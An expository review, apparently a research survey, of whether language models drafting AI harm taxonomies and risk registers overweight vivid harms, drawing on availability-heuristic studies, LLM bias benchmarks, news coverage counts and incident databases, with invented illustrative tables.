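# Salience bias in harm taxonomies drafted with language models

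## Harm taxonomies, risk registers and what salience bias would mean

A harm taxonomy is an organised list of kinds of harm, usually in categories and sub-categories. Many later taxonomies build on one from 2022, in which Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 harms from language models into six areas, ranging from toxic language to the environmental damage caused by running the models. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a hazard as a possible source of a bad outcome, a harm as the outcome itself, and a risk as the combination of the harm's likelihood and size. For example, a swimming pool is a hazard because someone could drown in it, and the drowning would be the harm.

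Organisations have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help draft harm taxonomies and risk registers. One concern is that these drafts may show salience bias, which means giving a harm more space or weight because it is vivid or widely reported, not because it is frequent or severe. A draft with this bias would cover terrorism and deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) at length and give little space to harms that never make the news. No published study appears to have tested a finished, model-drafted taxonomy for this bias, so the evidence is indirect.

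A risk register is narrower and more practical than a taxonomy. It is a working table of the risks to one system or project, with ratings, owners and planned responses. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, includes a template with twelve columns, including likelihood, impact, response cost, the person accountable and current status.

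People use taxonomies to build risk registers and for many other purposes. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) merged dozens of published frameworks into a taxonomy of seven domains and 24 subdomains. They suggest that developers use the subdomains as a checklist during design reviews and that auditors build their protocols around the domains. Derczynski and colleagues also had other users in mind, including policy makers who set minimum standards and red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults.

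### What an absent harm costs

Suppose a housing association puts a chatbot on its website to take repair requests and answer questions about rent. An invented register for it might look like this:

| Risk | Likelihood (1–5) | Impact (1–5) | Response | Owner | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot explains how to make a weapon | 1 | 5 | Hostile testing before each release | Security lead | £15,000 |
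| Fraudsters imitate the chatbot to collect rent | 2 | 4 | Warnings to tenants | Security lead | £8,000 |
| Chatbot reveals a tenant's arrears to a stranger | 2 | 4 | Identity check, quarterly audit | Data protection officer | £12,000 |
| Chatbot gives a wrong rent deadline | 3 | 2 | Weekly check of 50 answers | Tenancy manager | £5,000 |

The chatbot misreads requests a little more often when tenants write in a second language, and each of these tenants waits perhaps three extra days for a plumber. The register has no row for this harm, so nobody compares repair times by language, no manager is responsible for the difference, and none of the £40,000 is spent on reducing it. Westergård (2025), in *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant*, follows the risk researcher Aven in noting that a risk nobody has identified is unlikely to have a contingency plan, which makes its consequences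 worse.

Listing a risk does not guarantee that anyone will measure it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reviews whether existing frameworks lead from a named risk to a measurement or only catalogue risks, and it classes the repository of Slattery and colleagues as a catalogue. Some omissions are also deliberate. Westergård, drawing on earlier work, advises leaving out risks of low likelihood and low impact, since managing them can cost more than accepting them. This is sensible, but it most affects harms that many people share. A drafter who pictures one tenant waiting three days scores the impact as 1, but would probably score it higher when picturing two thousand tenants.

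### How a language model enters the drafting

The simplest use is free listing, in which someone types a short request, such as "list the harms this chatbot could cause", and keeps the answer. Only the request and the model's training shape the list. In a study that Westergård summarises, Collier and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 to identify risks connected with product recalls. They valued the new ideas it produced but found its estimates of likelihood and severity least helpful, an early hint that a model may be good at listing risks but bad at rating them.

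A structured prompt gives the model a form to fill in. Collier and colleagues also had ChatGPT produce a failure mode and effects analysis, which works through the ways a product or process can fail and the consequences of each. It is a kind of hazard analysis, a structured engineering procedure for finding how a system could cause harm before it does. Other prompts take their structure from a taxonomy. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prints one written for GPT-4.1, which asks for a single risk of a given use of AI, in fewer than ten words, with a tag from one of six categories based on Weidinger's areas. The risk must be specific, such as misjudging résumés because of non-English names, rather than "creates bias in the system". Fixed categories may help a draft cover neglected harms if someone asks for each category in turn, though this prompt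 leaves the choice to the model. The demand for concrete detail could have the opposite effect by favouring harms that are easy to picture.

In retrieval, the model works from past cases, usually drawn from an incident database, a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool of this kind built on 2,034 incidents. GPT-4o first reduces the description of a new product to eight features, such as its technology, field and users. A ranking model then scores every incident by how many features it shares with the product and how similar the two descriptions are. A language model uses the five best matches to write scenarios of how something similar might happen with the new product. An unreported harm has no record to retrieve, though the model may still describe harms beyond those in its five examples.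 *RiskRAG* (2025) gives the usual case for retrieval, that it reduces invented facts and improves accuracy on the task without additional training.

In fine-tuning, developers do train the model further, on chosen texts (here, reports of harm), and this shapes all its later answers. By Westergård's account, Esposito and colleagues (2024) tried both retrieval and fine-tuning in risk analysis. They credited retrieval with turning up new risks and fine-tuning with more accurate predictions. A slant is harder to trace in a fine-tuned model, because the model may absorb the proportions of different harms in its reports without any record of having done so. With retrieval, a tool can show the retrieved incident beside the entry it inspired.

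A model can also sort harms that people have already described. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million on Reddit. The model extracted short concepts from summaries of the posts and merged them in batches until about 43,000 remained. The researchers ranked these by the number of posts behind each and gave the top 20,000 to the model, which arranged them into 12 categories with 47 sub-categories. This procedure favours whatever people post about most. For instance, some posts concerned the concentration of power, but there were too few for the topic to get its own heading.

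### Where salience could act

Salience could distort a draft's choice of harms, the number of entries in each category, or the severity ratings. A draft can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, the housing association's model might list the slow repairs but still give nine entries to weapons and fraud and only one to unequal service. Or it might give the two groups equal numbers of entries but rate the severity of the slow repairs 1 out of 5.

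Counts of entries are hard to interpret because they depend on how finely the drafter divides harms or risks. In an example from Westergård's thesis, Inclus, a company that makes risk-management software, revised its own register with an assistant built on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The register shrank from 58 entries to 35, mostly because the assistant proposed merging duplicates. Operational risks went from 17% of the register to 31%, but their number only rose from 10 to 11. Their share grew mainly because the rest of the register shrank, so the increase need not reflect greater concern about operations.

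Ratings depend on the viewpoint in the prompt. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had a language model pick the relevant risks from a fixed taxonomy, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, while they varied the stakeholder in the prompt, such as a patient or a surgeon. GPT-4o had proposed the stakeholders. The picks conflicted on 20 of 30 risks for a fraud-detection system and on 10 of 47 for a medical diagnosis assistant. Some of this conflict may be an artefact of the method, because a risk counted for a stakeholder only if the model chose it under every rewording of the prompt that yielded any risks. Relevance is also a cruder judgement than severity. Still, a change of viewpoint that alters whether a risk counts at all probably affects severity ratings too.

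### Harms that are easy to overlook

A diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people or events that no single event stands out. The late plumbers are an example. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies running an AI system may be unable to detect such harm from their own data, and depend on the people affected to report it. The paper also lists how to count harm from one model that falls on many people as an open problem.

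A chronic harm builds up slowly. Housing officers who let the chatbot draft every letter may, after some years, lose the ability to write a difficult one themselves. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) mentions the loss of creativity and critical thinking across a society, and notes that databases which define an incident as a single event will seldom record such a loss.

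Some harms seldom reach news reports or incident databases, however often they occur. Even a harm that is sudden and obvious to the people involved can go unreported. One Reddit user in Rowe and colleagues' collection described a junior colleague pasting more than 200 customer records, with phone numbers and purchase histories, into an online chatbot. The company changed its rules and had good reason to keep the incident quiet. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) considers AI harms so widely underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm.

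Vivid harms can still be important. A chatbot that helped someone build a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe, so giving that possibility a long entry in a taxonomy would not be a mistake. Showing salience bias requires evidence that a harm gets more space or a higher rating than its frequency and severity justify.

How vivid a harm seems also depends partly on how it is described. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, used language models to write deliberately severe and surprising harm stories. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a little-used accessibility lift until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours. The underlying harm is slow, undramatic neglect. In their study of 29 practitioners, those who read such stories named more kinds of harm than those who read plainer ones, so vivid examples can broaden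 a list of harms as well as narrow it.

### Coverage, representation and the choice of a reference list

Measuring a slant in a draft requires a reference list, which is an independent list of harms to compare the draft with. Coverage is the share of the reference list that the draft contains. The representation ratio is a category's share of the draft divided by its share of the reference list, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

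Take an invented reference list of 40 harms and a draft with 30 entries:

| Category | Reference list | Draft | Representation ratio | Reference harms found in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 8 (20%) | 15 (50%) | 2.5 | 8 |
| Privacy | 8 (20%) | 6 (20%) | 1.0 | 5 |
| Unequal service | 12 (30%) | 6 (20%) | 0.67 | 6 |
| Loss of skills | 12 (30%) | 3 (10%) | 0.33 | 3 |

The draft contains 22 of the 40 harms, so its coverage is 55%. Several of its 15 entries on malicious use are variants of one another, so together they match only 8 harms. If an editor adds the 18 missing harms at one line each, coverage rises to 100%, but malicious use still has 15 of 48 entries and a ratio of about 1.6. Conversely, a draft of ten distinct harms from the list, split 2, 2, 3 and 3, has a perfect ratio in every category but a coverage of only 25%. Neither figure measures differences in severity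 ratings, which need a separate comparison.

Equal shares are not necessarily correct. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to newspapers. Heart disease caused 29% of the American deaths it counted in 2023 but received 2.8% of the New York Times's coverage of those causes, a ratio of about 0.1. Its authors do not think the two shares should match exactly. There are also good reasons for a taxonomy to depart from a ratio of 1, such as a category whose few harms are all catastrophic.

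The harder problem is finding a reference list, because nobody has a complete list of the harms of AI, whereas deaths have an official count. The March 2026 edition of the repository by Slattery and colleagues draws 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The average framework includes risks from only 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7% of the frameworks. A draft that looks thorough compared with one published list could therefore have many gaps compared with another.

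Merging the lists reduces gaps but leaves bias. The repository omits non-English frameworks and those limited to one sector or one kind of risk, and it doesn't record likelihood or severity. The number of its 1,725 risks that fall in a category shows how often people have written about that category. A representation ratio against the repository would measure how closely a draft resembles the literature, which may itself overrepresent vivid risks.

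Rowe and colleagues ran such a comparison on their Reddit taxonomy. It fully covered 13 of the 24 subdomains, partly covered 8 and missed 3, so its coverage is 54% or 88%, depending on whether partial matches count. The expert list also has gaps when compared with the Reddit taxonomy. It lacks headings for grief when a company discontinues an AI companion and for the trouble caused by adopting AI at work too early, among others. Reddit is a skewed source too, since its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

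Reference lists can also come from independent listing, in which people write their own list of harms before they see the model's draft. A list written afterwards may simply follow the draft. Similarly, the model may have been trained on published lists, so good coverage of them could partly reflect memorization. People who list independently have their own blind spots and may share the model's tendency to favor dramatic cases. Using several reference lists with different origins is a practical way to address these weaknesses. If the draft covers a category thinly compared with both an expert taxonomy and a collection of users' complaints, the slant of either list is a less likely explanation.

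## Tests of how people and language models judge vivid risks

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The shortcut often works because common things are usually easier to recall, but it misleads when examples come to mind for some other reason, such as heavy news coverage. Causes of death became a standard test of whether people exaggerate vivid risks, because answers can be checked against official statistics.

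### Causes of death in newspapers and in people's estimates

In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. The researchers plotted the estimates against the true figures and fitted a line to the points. Tornadoes, floods, homicide, car accidents and cancer lay above the line, so people gave them higher figures than they gave other causes of similar frequency. Asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease lay below it.

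The team also counted the deaths that a local daily newspaper reported in a year and measured the space it gave them, as Pachur (2024) recounts in *The perception of dramatic risks*. The newspaper reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, while tornadoes, which kill few people, ranked eighth. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. In a 1979 companion article, Barbara Combs and Slovic concluded that newspapers greatly underreported all forms of disease and overreported violent events such as fires, drownings and murders.

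Many later writers, including Kahneman in 2011, combined these findings and concluded that distorted coverage distorts people's judgement. However, Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed, either in newspaper coverage or in people's estimates. Pachur ran that test, and also searched for later studies that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates for at least half of the 41 causes. Only two qualified, one from Germany and one from Switzerland.

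For each study, Pachur ranked the causes by true frequency, by media coverage and by people's estimates. A cause is overcovered if it ranks higher by media coverage than by true frequency, and overestimated if it ranks higher by people's estimates than by true frequency. Another 250 people rated how dramatic each cause was, from 1 to 9. The table shows Bayes factors for the link between these ratings and each kind of distortion. Values above 1 favour a link and values below 1 favour no link, but values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive.

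| Study | People giving estimates | Link between drama and media distortion | Link between drama and distorted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 28,120 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 62 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 19,907 | 0.07 |

The media favoured dramatic deaths in all three studies, but people's estimates favoured them only in the American study. Across all three, dramatic causes gained about ten places on undramatic ones in the media's ranking of 41 causes. In people's ranking they gained about one place, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

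This is good evidence against the textbook account, though it doesn't prove that people judge risks without bias. When Pachur added eight datasets that had estimates but no measure of media coverage, the gain rose to about two places and the overall result became inconclusive. Rankings also don't show exaggeration that leaves the order unchanged. The analysis covers only people's estimates of deaths, so news coverage could still affect how much they worry.

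The number of deaths from each cause among people the participants knew did predict their estimates in all three studies. In the Swiss study, the deaths that participants recalled from the media leaned towards dramatic causes, but their estimates did not. Pachur suggests that people discount examples from the media when they have better ones from their own lives.

A language model has no relatives or neighbours to count, but its training text includes mortality tables and medical writing as well as news, so it may be able to correct for news coverage in other ways. The research on people therefore gives no firm prediction about models in either direction, and the case for salience bias in them needs separate arguments and tests.

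### Why a model might favour vivid harms

If people write more about dramatic harms than about dull ones, the text that models learn from will have the same slant. Pachur's analysis confirms this for media coverage of causes of death, but news is only part of a model's training text, and a similar slant in coverage of AI harms would need separate evidence. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, describe the training material of an early ChatGPT as about 45 terabytes of text, including Wikipedia, books and raw web pages. Medical textbooks cover undramatic causes of death such as diabetes at length, so the slant of the whole collection is probably weaker than that of a newspaper.

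During training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, so it should be more likely to name the harms that its training text mentions often. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, cite earlier work showing that models are weak on facts that appear rarely in their training data. This only partly supports the prediction, because failing to answer a question about an obscure fact is different from leaving an obscure harm off a list. Developers also train models further to follow instructions, which may change the proportions that a model learned from raw text.

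If a model stops listing harms after ten or twenty entries, the ones it is less likely to produce will tend to be missing. The size of this effect depends on how long the list is and how much more likely the model is to produce some harms than others.

Safety training could add to the slant. Developers train models to refuse certain dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons, and a model trained on thousands of examples from a few such categories may list those categories first when asked for harms. This is conjecture, and the effect could run the other way if the training made a model less likely to mention weapons. Comparing lists from the same model before and after safety training would help settle this.

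### A simplified sampling example

If each entry in a list is an independent draw from a large bag of harms, a harm that makes up a share *p* of the bag has probability 1 − *p* of being missed by one draw and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of being missed by all *n* draws. The harm therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which increases with the list's length, *n*.

| Share of mentions (*p*) | 10 draws | 30 draws | 100 draws |
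|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 89% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 26% | 63% |

A harm that accounts for a fifth of the mentions is very likely to appear in a list of ten, while one that accounts for a hundredth has about a one in ten chance. A drafter would need 299 draws to have a 95% chance of including the rarer harm.

Suppose the bag holds two vivid harms with a share of 20% each and sixty quiet harms with 1% each. After duplicates are removed, ten draws will contain, on average, 1.8 of the vivid harms and 5.7 of the quiet ones. Most of the entries are quiet harms, so a reader might well call the list balanced, even though it leaves out about 54 of the 60 quiet harms. Salience bias in the choice of harms can be hard to see from the draft alone, because vivid harms don't have to dominate the list.

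A second list of ten would probably contain different quiet harms. Someone who pooled ten such lists would have 100 draws and could expect to find about 38 of the 60.

Real models differ from this picture in several ways. They usually avoid repeating entries, which makes each quiet harm slightly more likely to appear. If a list of ten different entries includes both vivid harms, the other eight are quiet ones, so each of the sixty quiet harms has a 13% chance of appearing instead of 10%.

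Earlier entries in a list also influence later ones. After writing "deepfakes", a model may add voice cloning and disinformation because they are related, and so fill several places with one theme. But a model that first writes headings and then fills in each one may list harms it would otherwise rarely produce.

Pooling may help less than the formula suggests. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they pick a less likely word. At the lowest setting, a model nearly always picks the most likely word, so ten requests can return almost identical lists.

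Finally, *p* depends on the request. A model is much more likely to mention unequal repair times if the prompt mentions tenants, repairs and second languages than if it asks about "AI risks". A harm's share of the training text is therefore a poor guide to its share of any particular draft. The formula explains how modest differences in *p* can lead to omissions, but measuring how many harms a model leaves out requires counting the harms in real lists.

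### What ChatGPT kept when it retold a text

Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested whether a model is more likely to keep some kinds of content when it shortens a text. They used a transmission chain, a method from psychology that works like the game of telephone. ChatGPT-3 (version of 9 January 2023) summarised a story, then summarised its own summary, and so on. The researchers asked it only for a shorter version and allowed it to omit information. They ran five chains for each of five experiments, using stories from earlier studies of people.

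One experiment used a consumer report about a product that a friend wanted to buy, such as a running shoe. Some statements described a threat (the strap could cause sprained ankles), while others were negative but harmless (the fabric may smell) or neutral (the maker analyses how the customer runs). ChatGPT mostly kept the threats and dropped the rest, as people had done in the original study. It kept threat-related statements at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements, and negative statements at a rate only 7 points higher than neutral ones.

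In another experiment, which used a story about a girl flying to Australia, ChatGPT kept negative events more often than positive ones. It also mostly turned ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, into something bad.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the results to the human writing in the training data, but they did not examine that data. They also point out that a bias towards threats may be useful. For example, someone advising a friend about shoes should probably mention a risk of ankle injury before a bad smell.

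Every entry in a harm taxonomy describes a threat of some kind, so a preference for threats over neutral facts cannot explain why a draft would choose terrorism over slow repairs. This experiment is therefore not direct evidence of salience bias in harm lists. The model's choice of ankles over smell is more relevant, because both are drawbacks and the model kept the one with a physical injury. If the same preference applies when a model condenses a long list of harms, the model may keep injuries and drop inconveniences.

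The result matters most when drafting involves summarising, as in the Reddit study by Rowe and colleagues, where a model extracted harms from summaries of posts. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that most of the loss happened in the first summary, so even one round of summarising could remove the duller items. They did not vary the wording of the prompt, and an instruction to keep every harm, however minor, might well reduce the effect. They also caution that later models may behave differently.

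### Tests of availability

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a task on lethal events, adapted from the 1978 study of deaths, among dozens of tests of reasoning and judgement. The researchers gave the tests to 20 models released between 2022 and 2024 and compared the scores with those of people in earlier studies. GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek v2.5 and the two larger Qwen2.5 models were less prone than people to most of the biases in decision-making, and availability bias is not one of the two exceptions the researchers name.

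This counts against the idea that models simply absorb the slant of the news, since the more capable models did well even though they had presumably been trained on as many murder stories as the weaker ones. However, they may have memorised the answers, because mortality statistics are widely published and the task is decades old. Zhou and colleagues checked for memorised answers in three other tests by changing names and numbers, and most models scored about the same as before. The researchers did not make this check for the task on lethal events.

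For AI harms, whether a model has comparable figures matters more than whether it memorised the mortality figures. Nobody publishes an annual count of people whom chatbots have misled about their rent, for example. A model that knows the correct figures for diabetes and homicide could still judge such a harm by how often people write about it.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests 20 models for 30 biases, including availability, with 1,000 tests for each bias, all set in management decisions. In the availability test, a model estimates the probability of an outcome twice, once without an example and once after reading about a recent one. The score is the change divided by the larger of the two estimates. GPT-4o scored 0.13 on average, which is what a rise from 52% to 60% would give. It scored 0.60 for anchoring, in which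 an estimate shifts towards an irrelevant number.

The test shows the effect of an example in the prompt, so it has little bearing on harms that were common in the training text. It more closely resembles drafting with retrieval, as in the tool by Tang and colleagues that gives a model the five past incidents most similar to a new product. The small shift in GPT-4o is mildly reassuring for that use. Some shift is reasonable, because a recent case is evidence that such cases happen. But five incidents that all suggest the same harm may have more influence than one. The test also measured only the probability of a named outcome, so it could not detect whether examples lead a model to leave out other harms.

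*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024. It lists availability as one of four kinds of bias in how models process information, but its score for that group measures whether a model changes its choice when two options swap places, not the effect of vividness. GPT-4o-mini changed its choice in 30% of cases, Llama in 56% and Qwen in 66%. These results suggest a problem for severity ratings, since a model that compares two harms might favour one because of its position in the prompt.

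### Estimates of danger, deaths and cyber risk

Zhou and colleagues also compared how risky models and people consider various activities, using a standard questionnaire that covers ethical, financial, health and safety, recreational and social risks. The models rated risks as more serious than people did, above all in ethics and in health and safety. But the models were often less cautious than people when asked whether they would take part in the activities.

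Uniformly higher ratings would not be salience bias, because they would leave the order of harms in a register unchanged. The extra concern about ethics and health could change the order, for instance by moving financial harms down, but that would be a preference for certain subjects and not necessarily for vivid cases, since health harms include slow, undramatic ones such as years of poor sleep.

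Steinert and Kazenwadel's study comes closer to measuring how news coverage affects a model's figures. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes in the Israeli–Palestinian and Turkish–Kurdish conflicts, and put each question in the languages of both sides. In the attacker's language, the model gave estimates 34% lower (±11 points) than in the language of the group under attack, and was more likely to deny that the strike had happened. A simpler analysis of GPT-4 showed the same trends.

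The researchers then compared the answers with Arabic news reports from the days after each strike. GPT-3.5 gave significantly higher death tolls than the reports, whichever language the question was in. Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that the model could not match the strike to the correct death toll and instead gave the toll from a more famous attack or a running total for the conflict. They did not test this explanation directly, but it would explain the higher tolls.

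If they are right, prominent events can distort a model's numbers in a way that goes beyond the usual worry about salience bias. The model overstated the death toll of a little-known strike because it used the toll from a famous one. In a risk register, a model might likewise give a minor data leak the severity of a notorious one. The denials are closer to the usual worry, since a model could leave out an event that has little coverage in one language. They also suggest that the language of a prompt could affect which harms a model mentions.

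A study of cyberattacks found the opposite of what salience bias would predict. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine human experts how much AI would help attackers in one detailed scenario. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers also had language models simulate experts. The models' estimates were close to the human ones for probabilities, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds. For quantities, including the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, the models often predicted a much smaller effect of AI. They also estimated lower total risk, and the gap widened as the AI systems in the scenario became more capable.

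Hacking is a vivid, much-reported danger, so a model with a strong salience bias should have exaggerated it, but these models gave lower figures than the specialists. Nobody knows the true figures, so the models could be wrong, and the specialists may have exaggerated. Still, the result weighs against the idea that models exaggerate every dramatic risk, at least when someone gives them a structured scenario and asks for one number at a time.

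The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty than the human ones, especially about highly capable AI. For someone filling in a risk register, this may be a bigger problem than the lower figures. The human experts varied widely in their estimates of quantities, so a risk manager would see that the numbers were unreliable, but a model's narrower range could hide this.

### From judging a harm to thinking of it

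In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the danger by naming the cause of death, describing the airstrike or writing the shoe's drawbacks into the text. A model drafting a taxonomy from a short request has to come up with the harms itself, and it could be good at judging harms without being good at thinking of them. Similarly, a person may know that heart disease kills far more people than murder but still name murder first when asked about the dangers of city life.

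For this reason, the tests of estimation bear more on severity ratings than on the choice of entries. They still have some relevance to the choice, because a model that reasons before it answers could use frequency estimates to decide what to include. It is not known whether models do this when they draft a list of harms.

A further limit is that the batteries mostly cover models from 2022 to 2024, and their results conflict on what happens as models improve. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models generally made more rational judgements, while Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's bias and its size or general ability. Models that reason at length before answering also gave mixed results. On the tests of reasoning and bias in cognitive science, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.77 against 0.68 for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored slightly below its ordinary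 model V3. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the models of late 2026 have either kept or lost their predecessors' tendencies.

Causes of death could provide a more direct test. Researchers could repeatedly ask a current model to list the things that kill people in the United States, then compare how often each of the 41 causes appears with its official death count. In separate conversations, they could name each cause and ask the model to estimate its death toll. If diabetes were often missing from the lists but its estimate were accurate, the omission would not come from underestimating its toll, and drafters could get better results by giving the model the names of neglected harms. If the estimate were also too low, naming the harm would put it on the list, but the model would still rate it too low.

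## What news reports, incident databases and developers' documents record

Any slant in what people have written about AI may pass into a model's draft of a harm taxonomy through training or retrieval. Researchers have counted the harms in news articles, incident databases, developers' documentation and government documents. Most used the seven domains of the repository by Slattery and colleagues, so their counts can be roughly compared.

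### AI harms in the news

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched an index of world news for 40 terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and managed to download 31,252 articles. GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised the negative effects and assigned each to one of the seven domains. It found 36,793 negative effects in 12,385 articles.

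Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 36% of these articles and misuse by malicious actors in 33%. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20%, failures and limitations of AI systems in 19%, misinformation in 19%, and privacy and security in 15%. Human-computer interaction, which covers over-reliance on AI and the loss of human agency, was the least common at 9%.

The leading domain is a surprising one if journalists prefer vivid harms, because it includes job losses, inequality and energy use. However, it also includes the race between AI developers and governments' failures to regulate them, and the study gives figures only for whole domains, so it doesn't show how much coverage each harm received. The choice of outlets may also have helped put this domain first, since Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC supplied 30% of the American articles and business journalists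 write about the economy. The search terms probably had the opposite effect, since they included "deepfake" and "autonomous weapon" but no social problem such as unemployment.

To check GPT-4o's sorting, the researchers labelled 300 of the effects themselves. They used the F1 score to measure agreement. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the items in a category and wrongly adds few others. The average was 0.90, with a range from 0.76 for human-computer interaction to 1.00 for failures of AI systems. The figure for human-computer interaction, which covers over-reliance and lost agency, is therefore the least certain.

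The summaries could have added a slant, since in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's experiments ChatGPT tended to keep threats and drop duller details. But Allaham and colleagues compared 50 articles with their summaries and found a problem in only two.

Coverage differed significantly between countries in every domain except privacy and security. For example, socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. These may be differences between two newspapers rather than between countries, because the Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the South African articles and the Jerusalem Post 71% of the Israeli ones.

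The researchers also compared US outlets by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-biased outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harm in 26% of their articles, against 37% for left-biased outlets. They covered malicious use more often (43% against 36%), as well as discrimination and toxic content (36% against 25%). But the two sides often meant different things by discrimination. Right-biased outlets complained that chatbots were skewed against conservatives, while left-biased outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. A taxonomy could give discrimination the same share as the news does and still leave out most of what one side means by it.

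*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study that uses different categories, examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Economic risks appeared in 25% of the articles, cognitive risks (including emotional harm, over-reliance and the loss of human creativity) in 14%, existential risks (such as human extinction or a loss of control over AI) in 7%, and environmental risks in only 2%. Environmental harm therefore probably accounts for very little of the high figure for socioeconomic and environmental harm in the six-country study.

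These figures are less reliable than those for the six countries. GPT-4o's average F1 score was only 0.60, and the researchers reported just the six of their twelve categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant items. Both studies also leave out paywalled articles and articles in other languages.

### How a harm becomes an incident

Incident databases record specific cases, while journalists can also write about trends and forecasts. A harm gets an entry only if it takes the form of an event, someone notices it and connects it with AI, someone makes it public, and the database's editors receive and accept a report.

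The probabilities of meeting these conditions multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that fraudsters using cloned voices harm 10,000 people in a year, and that chatbots giving wrong advice about rent harm another 10,000. If 90% of the fraud victims notice, 2% of those cases become public and half of the public cases enter the database, the database will contain 90 cases of fraud. If 20% of the misled tenants notice, one in a thousand of those cases becomes public and half of the public cases enter the database, it will contain one case of wrong advice. Fraud would look 90 times as common as wrong advice, even though each harmed the same number of people. A gradual loss of skills would have no entries.

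Counts of real incidents are similarly lopsided. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* analyses 499 incidents from two databases, one of which requires an incident to be "sudden". Impersonation or identity theft occurred in 108 of them and political manipulation in 95. Only two involved environmental harm, one job loss and one over-reliance. The researchers recorded at most two harms per incident and chose the most severe when there were more, which may have excluded some less noticeable harms. They suspect that people overreport deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand, and underreport unauthorised use of AI at work, which employees have reason to hide.

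A diffuse harm can still enter a database if it eventually causes an event. In 26 of the 499 incidents, AI-generated material flooded a place meant for human work. Several magazines, for instance, received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submission pages. No single story did much damage, but reporters could write about the closures.

An event can also qualify as an incident when nobody has suffered harm. For *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) gathered 35 incidents involving AI-generated speech from three public databases and an internal one. In two of them, journalists had cloned their own voices to show that criminals could fool the voice checks used by banks and tax offices. The researchers built a taxonomy from these incidents, but also drew on older taxonomies for kinds of harm they expected in future and had not seen in any incident.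 A taxonomy drafted from incidents alone would miss such harms.

The number of entries in incident databases is small. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, the best-known collection, gained 109 entries between February and April 2026, or about 36 a month for the whole world. Some of them described older events.

### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the entries in that database and rate their severity in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The initiative warns that because the scale rates individual incidents, it misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. Each late repair in the housing example would probably rate as negligible.

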